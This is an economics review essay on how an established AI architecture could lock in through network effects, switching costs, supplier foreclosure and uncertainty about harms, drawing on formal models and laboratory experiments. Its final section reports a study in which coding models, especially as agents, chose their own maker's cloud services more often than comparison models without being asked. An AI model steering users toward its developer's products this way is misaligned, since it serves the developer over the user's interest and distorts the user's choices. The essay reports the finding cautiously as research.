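Today's AI market most closely resembles the case in which a company with many users develops the new technology itself. The company can put the new model behind its existing interface and keep that interface compatible with existing tools, so its customers don't have to agree on when to switch.

Such a firm could provide A to the early group in the first period and move both groups to B in the second. With B worth 22, the total is 10 + 37 + 37 = 84, minus the cost of switching. If that cost is below 10, this is better than waiting, which gives 74. The firm may keep much of the gain by raising its prices, but users are no longer stuck on the old architecture.

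The firm can gain from switching only what its customers will pay for. If 5 of B's advantage of 12 per group is safety for other people, moving both groups is worth at most 14 to the firm, although it is worth 24 to society. If the move costs 20, the firm will leave everyone on A because, although a single owner can solve the coordination problem, the externality remains.

A dominant firm's existing profits are another reason for it to delay. A firm that earns 100 a year from the old system and would earn 130 from a new one gains only 30 by introducing it, while a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain 130. This is the replacement effect, which goes back to *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962). Arrow's result concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product, and a monopolist that isn't worried about a rival getting there first. If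 a rival could introduce the new system, the dominant firm would risk losing the original 100 as well, and would have much more reason to introduce it itself.

New products can also reverse the result. In one model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that sells both the old and the new product has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing against the old product's seller, but only if the new product is higher quality. A firm that owns both products can avoid price competition between them. "Quality" here means something buyers value, so a successor that is safer for outsiders but no better for customers would not qualify.

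A dominant firm may also replace its technology too soon. *Another Perspective on Planned Obsolescence* (Ruiz, 2002) summarises two models of this, Waldman's from 1993 and Choi's from *Network Externality, Compatibility Choice, and Planned Obsolescence* (1994). In both, a monopolist introduces incompatible new versions too quickly so that existing customers have to buy again. Choi also lets the monopolist choose whether to make the new version compatible.

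A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive can be. Existing users own A, which is worth 10 to them, plus 15 if new users join them. The firm can sell A to the new users for 25, or it can withdraw A and sell everyone an incompatible product B, which is worth 12 plus the same network benefit. New users will pay 27 for B, and old users will pay up to 17 to avoid being left alone on A. Selling B raises the firm's revenue from 25 to 44, but raises the total value to users only from 50 to 54. The firm would therefore be willing to spend up to 19 on developing B, although society gains only 4. Of the 17 that old users pay, 15 is for a network benefit they would have had anyway if the firm had kept selling A.

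These models are about products that customers buy once and keep. Customers usually pay for AI services by the month or by use, so the developer can keep charging them without replacing the product. This weakens the motive for planned obsolescence. But a new version may still impose switching costs, such as when a hospital has to repeat its tests of the system.

Ruiz adds that some network benefits take time to develop, since programmers need to write software for a new system and users need to learn its faults. Each customer then has a reason to let others adopt first. A monopolist can overcome this reluctance by varying prices across customers and over time. But if competitors can soon copy the new version, customers may wait both for the network to grow and for the price to fall. In his model, this delay occurs mainly when the network effect is strong and the new version is a large improvement.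 A much better AI architecture could therefore spread more slowly because people expect cheap copies of it.

Two other papers describe a monopolist that invests too little. In *R&D Investment, Planned Obsolescence, and Network Effects*, Hahn and Kim find that with strong network effects it spends less on developing a new product than it would if it could commit to a plan in advance. *Planned Obsolescence and the Quality Choice of Durable Goods* finds that, for some levels of research cost, the monopolist has too little incentive to make a major change instead of a minor one. Both papers measure "too little" against the plan the firm would have liked to commit to, which is not necessarily the best plan for society. A dominant AI developer could similarly release frequent new versions of the same architecture and postpone the more expensive switch to a different one.

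Competition can also affect when a firm upgrades. In *Planned Obsolescence with Network Effects*, Gutiérrez (2021) models an established firm facing a newcomer with a better product. The established firm's larger network protects it at first, but if the market lasts long enough, network effects strengthen the better product and the newcomer gets the larger share. The established firm therefore has a reason to end the contest early by launching a new product of its own. The economist Chun-Hui Miao describes another motive. When many firms sell add-ons for a system, its owner may launch a new system with its own add-on built in to take profit from those firms, even if society would be better off without the new system. Companies that build agent tools for one developer's models could lose profit to that developer in the same way.

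### A supplier that competes with its own customers

Many AI companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. They may also sell finished applications that compete with those customers' products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that does both. Economists use the term vertical foreclosure for a supplier's use of its control over an essential input to put rivals at a disadvantage in another market. An AI company could do this without raising its prices, for example by giving rival applications slower responses or fewer features.

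Besanson assumes that the quality of application i is

Q_i = α·q_i + (1 − α)·e_i,

where q_i is the quality of the model service it receives, e_i is its developer's own effort, and α is the importance of the model service. The provider chooses q_i for every rival. Worse service sends some of a rival's users to the provider's own application, but it may also make the rival stop buying API access. The provider gives its own application better service if

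α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η/q_i.

The left side is the gain from winning users, which depends on the profit margin m on the provider's own application, that application's market share s_U and each rival's share s. The right side is the API revenue at risk, which depends on the API price p, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market and the sensitivity η of that probability to service quality. The provider therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own application is very profitable, API access is cheap, or rivals have no alternative provider.

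In a two-period version, rivals first spend money building their products around the provider's API. The provider treats them well to attract them, then worsens the service until they are just indifferent between staying and paying the cost of switching. In another extension, the provider keeps its most capable model for its own products and selected partners. Besanson notes that restricting a dangerous model may benefit society, so withholding access does not by itself show an attempt to harm competitors.

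This mechanism mainly locks customers in to a vendor, because the provider can treat rivals badly whatever architecture it uses. But it could also protect an old architecture. Independent applications that work with several companies' models would give the maker of a new architecture a way to reach users. If a dominant provider weakened them, the newcomer might have to build and market its own applications.

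The model has only one provider, while Besanson counts three major ones in the business market as of April 2026. Software that sends requests to several companies' models also makes it easier for a mistreated customer to leave. Microsoft has added Anthropic's Claude models to its Copilot assistant, which had relied on OpenAI's. Besanson takes this as a sign that competition and regulators are restraining Microsoft.

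The figures for individual companies deserve little weight. Besanson chose several of the inputs by judgement and presents the results as a rough comparison of risk, not as estimates from data. For Google, he reports a difference of about 0.27 between the service quality of its own applications and that of rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. He says readers can reproduce such figures by putting the listed values into his formula, which subtracts the right side of the condition from the left and divides by a cost parameter set to 1. With the values he lists for Google (α = 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side is at most 0.084, whatever the market shares, and the right side is at least 0.0375. The formula therefore gives a difference of at most about 0.05, not the reported 0.27.

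No public data systematically measure whether providers give their own applications better service. Besanson proposes testing this by sending identical requests through a company's own application and its API over several months. Even a measured difference could have an innocent cause. When developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson points out that a capacity shortage or a change in the kind of work people sent could have produced the same complaints.

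## Models of waiting under uncertainty about harm

The early users in Choi and Thum's model know what they will get if they wait. With AI, nobody knows how much harm today's architecture will do, or whether a different one would do less. Waiting then has a further advantage, which economists call option value, because people may learn more about these harms before they make a choice they can't undo.

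### A worked case

Suppose an AI system is worth 10 to its user in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it proves harmful at the start of the second period, and anyone who goes on using it then causes damage of 80, most of it to other people. Assume for now that the truth comes out whether or not anybody is using the system. (The figures are illustrative and come from none of the models discussed below.)

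If the user can't stop using the system after adopting it, adopting now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 4 to society, so adoption passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the user waits, and adopts in the second period only if the system has proved harmless, the value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting gives up a sure benefit of 10 in the first period but avoids a net loss of 70 one time in five, which is worth 14 on average. With these payoffs, adoption passes the cost-benefit test if the chance of harm is below 25%, but waiting is better if the chance is above about 14%.

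A user who bears only a quarter of the damage gets 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16 from adopting now and 8 from waiting, so the user adopts now. This user commits too soon even though the example has no network effects and no rival technology.

Now suppose the user can leave in the second period at a cost s. Adopting now and leaving if the system proves harmful is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2s, or 18 − 0.2s. This beats waiting whenever s is below 50. If leaving costs 5, adopting now is worth 17, more than twice as much as waiting.

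However, the user will leave a harmful system voluntarily only if s is below 10, because staying brings the user a benefit of 10 and a cost of 20, a net loss of 10. If s is between 10 and 50, society gains from early adoption only if somebody forces the user to leave or helps pay for leaving. Otherwise the value falls back to 4, and waiting would have been better.

### Early users when technologies improve at random

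Choi combined the option to wait with network effects in *Irreversible Choice of Uncertain Technologies with Network Externalities* (1992; final version 1994). As Mason and Weeds describe it in *Networks, Options and Preemption* (2000), the model has two users and two technologies with random returns. The first user can adopt either technology in either of two periods, while the second can adopt only in the second period. Neither considers how their choice will affect the other. Choi finds that the first user's effect on the second matters more than the reverse, and that the first user therefore commits too soon.

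In a simplified example of how uncertainty matters, technology A is worth 10 to the first user in period 1 and 20 to each of two users in period 2. Technology B arrives in period 2 and is equally likely to be worth 20 + v or 20 − v. If both users have the same technology in period 2, each gets another 15. If the first user waits, both can choose whichever technology turns out better.

| v | First user gets by adopting A | First user gets by waiting | Total if first user adopts A | Total if first user waits | First user's choice |
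|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 37.5 | 80 | 75 | Adopts, as is best for society |
| 12 | 45 | 41 | 80 | 82 | Adopts too soon |
| 17 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 73.5 | 87 | Waits, as is best for society |

In this example, greater uncertainty about B encourages the first user to wait, because it makes a later choice more valuable and makes the second user less likely to follow the first. When v is 17 and B turns out well, the second user prefers using B alone, worth 37, to joining the first user on A, worth 35.

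Mason and Weeds show that uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. Choi's model fixes which firm adopts first, but in theirs two firms compete to do so because the first adopter gains an advantage, such as a good web address. One firm then adopts as soon as leading is no worse than following, even though it would have preferred to adopt later. If network effects are strong enough, a little uncertainty makes this firm adopt even earlier. Companies that fear losing AI customers or staff to a faster rival may similarly refuse to wait for information that all of them would find useful.

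Choi also finds that a policy that is best after the fact can reduce welfare overall. To illustrate with the last row of the table, suppose the first user has adopted A and B turns out to be worth 37. A regulator who steps in at this point would make A the standard, because the two users get 70 together on A and only 57 apart. But if the first user expects this, adopting A early becomes worth 45, more than the 43.5 from waiting, so the first user adopts and the total falls from 87 to 80. The same happens if the first user can pay the second slightly more than 2 to join. Similarly, a government that promised to protect users of today's AI architecture from being left behind could encourage more people to depend on that architecture.

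Choi's third result is that the owner of an emerging technology may choose research that is too "safe", meaning that its outcome varies little, not that the technology does little harm. The following example shows one way this can happen, though Choi's own argument may differ. Suppose B's owner already sells an early version worth 11 in period 1 and earns the same margin on every sale. It can either make B worth 21 in period 2 for certain or try an unusual design that is equally likely to be worth 41 or 1.

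- With the certain improvement, the first user takes B at once and the second follows. The owner makes two sales and the users get 83 in total.
- With the unusual design, the first user does better by waiting to see how it turns out. Both users take B if it succeeds and A if it fails. They get 91 on average, but the owner can expect only one sale.

The owner chooses the certain improvement. An AI developer that needs customers now could likewise prefer dependable improvements to the transformer over a design that might be much easier to check but might not work at all.

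### How gradually an economy should adopt

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the idea of waiting to a whole economy. The economy's many sectors start with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

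Sector i should adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The new technology produces αQ_N in each sector and, after a disaster, causes damage of δ_i·Q_N. The left side of the condition is the immediate gain from adopting. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the probability that the sector can't return to the old technology. The bracket is what a sector loses if it is stuck, which is the old technology's output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

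The model represents lock-in with η. If every sector could always go back to the old technology, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new one as soon as it produced more. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a value for η and do not explain where it comes from. The model has no network effects, so it can show why lock-in would justify caution but not whether AI users will be locked in.

Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so it is best for the least dangerous sectors to adopt a new technology first and for the others to follow gradually. Adoption usually speeds up over time. But when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. One reason is that damage grows with the technology's quality. The other is that faster improvement moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay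 sacrifices relatively little of it. The first reason assumes that a more capable technology does proportionately more damage. This seems reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, but it would not hold for an AI architecture that became easier to control as it improved.

The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, gives a numerical illustration. The new technology has a 20% initial probability of being the disastrous kind, in which case the expected wait for a disaster is 20 years. Damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that adopt the technology would be stuck with it. On these assumptions, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage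 points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

These periods depend heavily on η. If only one sector in twenty would be stuck and everything else stays the same, the formula gives full adoption after about 15 years in the slower-growth case instead of about 43. A policy that made AI systems easier to replace could therefore justify using them decades earlier.

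Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so a dangerous sector might be among the first to adopt. A tax on use equal to the expected damage each firm ignores would correct both problems. In the worked case, the tax on adopting now would be 12, which would give the user the same choice as society, between 4 and 8.

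The government would need to know a great deal to set the right tax for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely while the others must wait until a set date. The sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt, while a single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but not reorder it. Combining the two generally works better than using either alone.

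### Harms that people discover only through use

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a disaster equally fast however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that many misuses come to light without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and objects that some harms appear only once people use a technology. His examples, given in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in Economic Policy, include the cost of misinformation, disruption to education and possible job losses to AI.

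In Gans's model, a regulator chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the regulator finds out before the second period with probability x, so the chance of finding out rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

If adoption is reversible and we ignore discounting, full adoption is worthwhile when μ is below 2b/(b + d). Without the chance to learn, μ would have to be below b/d. For a benefit of 10 and damage of 40, the limit rises from 25% to 40%. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good may therefore still want people to adopt it, since one bad period reveals whether to continue. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in this formula where its own calculation of welfare gives a plus. The minus sign would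 wrongly put the limit at 67%.)

If adoption is irreversible, there is again a case for caution, because people who adopt the technology to learn about it cannot give it up if it proves harmful. Full adoption is still best when the risk is small enough, but at a somewhat higher risk it is better for only part of the economy to adopt at first.

The objection reverses the ranking in the worked case. If nobody uses the system in the first period, its risk is still 20% in the second. Adopting it then would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so society would never adopt it, and waiting would be worth 0 instead of 8. Irreversible adoption now is still worth 4, so it becomes the better choice.

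A small trial may be better than either. Suppose a tenth of users adopt irreversibly, and their experience shows whether the system is harmful. They gain 1 in the first period. In the second, there is an 80% chance that everybody gains 10 and a 20% chance that the trial users are stuck with a net loss of 7. The trial's expected value is 1 + 8 − 1.4 = 7.6, almost as much as waiting was worth when information was free.

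On Gans's assumption, however, a trial with a tenth of users would have only a one in ten chance of detecting the harm. If the trial found nothing, the risk would still be 18%, too high for the rest to adopt. The best policy would therefore be for about 86% of users to adopt at once, for a value of only 4.3. The case for early mass adoption depends on how many users it takes to reveal a harm. A few testers may be enough to find out whether an AI agent can break into a computer, but it could take millions of users to find out how AI affects schooling or elections, and by then it might be hard to stop using it.

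Gans accepts that the harms of AI may be hard to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### Firms that run a pilot first

Individual firms have their own reasons for small trials. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. Deployment earns money immediately but has a large cost that the firm can't recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of any later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing at first, but the firm learns skills that make a later system more valuable. After piloting or waiting, the firm sees how far AI has progressed and deploys only if doing so is profitable.

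Tewari uses "architecture" to mean how a firm builds AI into its operations, not how the model is designed. With a modular installation, the firm can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it, so it benefits from a larger share of later progress.

In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12, and the quality of AI is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8. If the installed system can benefit from only 20% of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117, so the firm runs a pilot. If the system can benefit from 80% of it, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The firm switches from a pilot to immediate deployment when the share reaches about 48%.

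If the expected quality is 2.4 instead, that share rises to about 73%. Faster progress makes AI more valuable, but here it also makes the firm less willing to commit to a system that can't keep up. Greater uncertainty about progress likewise favours pilots and waiting, since the firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints.

Firms that behaved like this would reduce the danger of architecture lock-in. Those with rigid systems would delay deployment, and those that deployed early would have systems able to accept a successor. But Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, offers no data showing that firms behave this way and ignores that modularity can make a system slower and more expensive. The model also largely omits competition, although fear of losing customers could push firms to deploy earlier. It leaves out harm to outsiders entirely, so a firm may be satisfied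 with a pilot that provides no information about such harm.

### Two architectures whose harms are unknown

People may discover the harms of today's architecture by using it, but this teaches them little about the harms of an alternative that nobody uses. Gans (2024) studies this problem in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* using a model with two architectures, A and B. Scientists choose which to work on, and each success raises that architecture's quality by one step. Each architecture is harmful with probability μ, and people can discover the harm only by using it.

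If A improves in the first period and B does not, most scientists work on A in the second. Neither they nor users would pay anything to switch, but further work on A promises higher profits. If everyone uses A and no harm appears, people conclude that A is safe, while B seems as risky as before. Gans notes that a regulator might then want to restrict B in advance. An established AI architecture could gain the same advantage over a safer successor just because people have more experience with it. However, people can conclude that A is safe only if any harm would have appeared in the first period, and a lack of observed harm from today's transformers would be weaker evidence about the safety of far more capable ones.

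The market may also fail to test B. Suppose A is worth 10 a period to each of 100 users, while B is equally likely to be worth 12 or 2. Whoever tries B loses 3 on average in the first period and can expect to gain only 1 in the second from knowing which is better. No user will try it, even though the expected loss is only 3 and the knowledge would be worth 1 on average to each of the 100 users. Everyone may stay with A indefinitely, even without network effects or switching costs. This could be third-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, because someone could have found out that B was better. A small publicly funded trial would solve the problem if it was informative.

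Gans finds that it is sometimes better for society to "double down" on the harmful architecture than to spread its research across both. Suppose each step of quality is worth 10 and the harm, if any, is 15. A has advanced one step and proved harmful, so it is not worth using. Another step would make it worth 20 − 15 = 5. A first step for B would make B worth 10 − 15μ on average, where μ is the chance that B is harmful. If μ is above one third, A is the better research bet, and society should put more than half of its scientists on it.

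This result holds only if the benefits of A grow while its harm stays the same. Gans acknowledges that if harm grows in proportion to quality, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, progress can't turn a harmful technology into a worthwhile one. The argument for improving the transformer instead of replacing it therefore depends on whether its benefits grow faster than its harm.

### Liability compared with advance restrictions

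Gans then compares four policies for the case where A has proved harmful. He finds that a ban on research is the worst, a ban on adoption is better, a tax on use is better still, and liability for actual harm is at least as good as the tax.

- A ban on research into A leaves people free to go on using the existing version, which is worth 10 and does damage of 15.
- A ban on adopting A stops this, but also prevents people from using an improved version worth 20.
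- A tax of 15 on A allows the improved version and discourages the existing one. But the government has no evidence against B and so does not tax it, although B may be harmful too. Too many users and scientists then move to B.
- Under liability, users of either architecture pay if it does harm. They therefore take the risk from B into account before anybody has proved it.

Liability works less well when the people responsible can't pay. If B is worth 10 and does damage of 15, those who profit from it can pay at most 10, so they still use it too much. Gans finds that liability is nevertheless at least as good as the tax in his model, but he concedes that bans are easier to impose in practice. The case for bans is also stronger if the harm exceeds 20, the most that either architecture can be worth in the model, because then no amount of progress would make a harmful architecture worth using.

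The same limit appears in the worked case. A user who had to pay the full 80 would expect 4 from adopting and 8 from waiting, and so would wait. A user who would go bankrupt after paying 20 would expect 16 from adopting and 8 from waiting, and so would adopt. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could estimate the risk, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe whose losses exceeded its assets.

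Gans's ranking also depends on firms being able to change architecture freely in the second period. If they can't, liability has to discourage them before they adopt, because a later penalty will not undo the choice. Acemoglu and Lensman leave taxes imposed after a disaster out of their analysis partly for this reason, since by then every firm that can abandon the technology has already done so. A restriction on early adoption does not depend on firms being able to leave later or pay for the damage. But while it lasts, people forgo the technology's benefits and, if Gans is right about how they learn, some of the evidence that would show whether the restriction was necessary.

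## Laboratory experiments on getting stuck with the worse option

Historians still dispute whether the QWERTY keyboard was worse than its rivals. In a laboratory, economists set the payoffs themselves, so they know which option is worse. Hossain and Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) was, as far as they knew, the first study to test lock-in this way.

### Head starts that did not last

Eighty people took part in groups of four, according to a summary from Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like sellers and buyers. In each of 15 periods, every player chose a platform, which worked like a marketplace. Players earned more when people of the other type chose the same platform, and less when someone of their own type did. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods, and after that players could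 choose between two.

In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) give the payoffs for both versions of the game and describe a change they later made to each.

| One player's payoff per period, after the access fee | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is on the better platform | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone is on the worse platform | 7 | 8 |
| The player is alone on the better platform | 1 | 1 |
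| The player is on the worse platform with both players of the other type and nobody of the same type | 8 (later raised to 19) | 9 (later raised to 20) |

Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's main result that no group got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs. When the better platform arrived later and cost more to join, it took four periods to reach 90% of the market. When the worse platform arrived later, it attracted some players for two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that theorists worry about this kind of lock-in far more than real markets justify.

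But these players lost very little if a move failed. In Game 1, a player who leaves the group on the worse platform earns 1 instead of 7 for that period. If the others follow in the next period, the player then earns 2 more per period than before and recovers the loss after three periods. In Game 2, recovering the loss takes seven periods, and the players had ten in which to choose freely. They could also switch back without penalty. A company that has to rebuild its software for a new AI architecture would risk much more by moving first.

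Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, tested other payoffs in markets of four or eight players, over four rounds of 15 periods. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), the researchers expected two platforms to survive in half of the markets, but nearly all the markets ended up with one, even when the platforms were identical. If one platform was more efficient, it generally won. Two platforms lasted side by side only when each suited a different type of player and players cared much more about this fit than about any difference in quality.

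Heggedal and Helland point out an exception in some of the 2011 markets, where the better platform was the riskier choice and its share stayed at around 50 to 60%.

A hypothetical game with two players shows how a better option can be riskier. If both choose B, each gets 10, and if both choose A, each gets 8. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 6 and the one who chose B gets nothing. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option expects 7 from A and 5 from B, and so chooses A. B is the better choice only if the other player's chance of choosing it is above two-thirds.

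Keser, Suleymanova and Wey study such thresholds, which they call critical masses, in *Technology Adoption in Critical Mass Games*. In their experiment, players' choices depended on both how much better B was and how risky it was. A safer AI architecture could likewise be best for everyone if everyone used it, but too risky for a company that doesn't know what others will do.

### One payoff that broke coordination

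Heggedal and Helland repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment with 108 students in Norway, again using groups of four and a five-period head start. With the original payoffs, between 93% and 99% of students' choices in the final round were for the better platform, depending on the session.

In half of the sessions, they raised only the payoff in the last row of the table. A player earns this payoff when, for example, they are the only seller on the worse platform and both buyers are there. Nobody can earn it by leaving a group that has settled on the better platform, and raising it does not change a player's best response to any combination of the others' choices. In theory, the increase should have made little difference in Game 1, where the better platform was still the safer choice.

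Instead, the better platform's average share in the final round fell to 24% in one session, 33% in another and 51% in the third. Heggedal and Helland think the players learned by repeating whatever had paid well, so someone who once earned 19 on the worse platform was likely to go back to it. An AI toolmaker could be similarly tempted to stay with an old architecture after its rivals have left, because it may then have the remaining customers to itself.

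The better platform also had a larger share when it had the head start. In Game 1 with the higher payoff, its share was 51% when it came first and 24% when the worse platform did. With the original payoffs, the shares were 99% and 93%. Both differences are statistically significant, although each comparison includes only eight to ten groups.

Heggedal and Helland don't regard these failures as lock-in. With the higher payoff, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs, and the paper states that groups rarely, if ever, settled together on the worse platform. But its figures for individual groups suggest that some groups did get stuck there, if only for a short time. In one of the 15 groups with the higher payoff, the better platform got 5% of choices in the final round (2 of 40), so all four players must have been on the worse platform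 in at least eight of the ten periods. In two other groups the share was 10% (4 of 40), so all four players were on the worse platform in at least six periods.

### When the first move is irreversible

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) tested Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, in which the keenest users move first and others follow. Students played 1,913 games in pairs. Each player privately learned how much the new platform was worth to them, a random value between 0 and 10. They could move at once or wait to see what their partner did, but they could not move back.

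Each player got 7 if both stayed on the old platform and v + 2 if both moved. A player who stayed while the partner moved got 5. A player who moved alone got v in one version of the game and v/2 in the other.

Players followed their partner readily but were less willing to move first when doing so was risky. Among those who should have waited and then copied their partner, 87 to 90% moved if the partner had moved, and 92 to 93% stayed if the partner had stayed. In the version that paid v to a lone mover, moving first was completely safe for players with a v above 7, and 92% of them did so. In the other version, such players could end up with less than they already had, and only 71% of them moved first. If AI customers behave similarly, finding the first large customers for a safer architecture will be harder than persuading the rest to follow.

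In one further session, 20 players could send a non-binding message before choosing. When both partners preferred the same platform, they nearly always said so and then chose it. Heggedal and colleagues find that such messages improve the overall result, while insuring people who move alone or subsidising joint moves makes it worse. An industry might therefore benefit from asking companies whether they would switch.

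They also describe an experiment by Brindisi and colleagues (2014) in which players were unsure how good the new option was, rather than how much their partner liked it. The partner's move then had much less influence. The players' uncertainty is closer to that of AI customers, who would have to judge whether a new architecture was safer.

In these games, players wait for a partner to act, whereas early users in Choi and Thum's model wait for a better technology that does not exist yet. The experiments with a head start don't test whether people would wait for one either, because the players had to use the first platform for five periods. These experiments show how people leave an old technology, but not whether they adopt one too soon.

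### From students to firms

The groups that did well had advantages over AI customers. They were small, played repeatedly, and knew all the payoffs. They also knew exactly when the other platform would open to everyone, which gave them an obvious moment to switch together.

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate when the result depends on everyone. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had players choose how much effort to make and paid them according to the lowest effort in the group. Pairs who played together repeatedly usually reached the best outcome, whereas groups of about 15 fell to the worst. This is because each additional player makes it less likely that everyone will join in. If each of the others does so with a probability of 90%, the chance that they all do is 73% with three others but only 21%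 with 15.

A new AI architecture could succeed without every company adopting it, so its prospects should be better than this calculation suggests. A few large developers could also switch on behalf of millions of customers, so the behaviour of small groups may be a reasonable guide to how developers would act, though not to how a market of independent buyers would.

Experiments with other products give mixed results. Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017), in *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, gave people a new way to pay that was best for society if everyone used it. Either method could win, depending on the fee for accepting the new one and on the choices of participants on each side of the market. Outside the laboratory, Boudreau (2021), in *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations*, invited 16,349 people to join a real platform and randomly varied what the invitations said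 about the expected number of users. He found evidence that expectations were crucial to early adoption.

These results show that a head start can lock in the worse technology but doesn't always do so. We can't estimate from them how often lock-in happens among firms, which have contracts, larger sums at stake and staff to retrain.

### Coding models that choose their maker's services

In all these experiments, people choose for themselves. Programmers now leave many technical choices to AI models, and some of these models come from companies that also sell online services a program might use. A model that tended to choose its maker's services could expand the company's installed base without any customer deciding to buy those services.

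In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with such a connection on 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or converting speech to text, for which several companies offer comparable services. Each model wrote code for each task five times, each time from a differently worded request that did not say which company to use. Three models from companies without competing services in the test (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did the same tasks for comparison.

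Seven of the connected models also worked as agents, each building projects of ten files. In each project, four files repeated the original tasks and two contained supporting code. The other four did unrelated jobs, such as translating text in a messaging project, and could use any company's services.

The first two columns of figures show, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose its own company's services than the comparison models did.

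| Model and company | Single answers | Agent projects | First file uses own company's services | Own company's share in the four unrelated files, if the first file used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 | 75.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +7.9 | +18.2 | 40.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI/Microsoft) | +0.5 | +6.9 | 27.3% | 58.8% |
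| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The results for single answers are weak evidence of favouritism. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 47% of the time, but Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose them almost as often, at 45%. The comparison models also differed widely, from 19% for xAI's model to 34% for Mistral's. A gap of a few points could therefore reflect different training data.

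The agent projects provide stronger evidence. All seven models chose their own company's services more often than any comparison model did. The margin was large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, but tiny for some others. GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft's or OpenAI's services 26.8% of the time, slightly less often than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus did.

Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably help. It cut Nova Pro's preference in agent projects from 51 points to 11, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13 to 20.

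The last column is harder to interpret because Catal and colleagues don't subtract a comparison figure from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71% of its work on the four main files, so much of its 90% may come from a general preference for Google rather than from the first choice. The evidence of carry-over is clearer for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which rarely chose Alibaba otherwise, but its figure comes from only nine projects. Using one supplier throughout a project can also be sensible, because there are fewer accounts and passwords to manage.

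The test measured the code, not the reasons for it, and Catal and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof of intent. It covered only Python and included no Anthropic model. It also didn't follow developers to see whether they accepted the model's choice or how hard it would have been for them to change it later.

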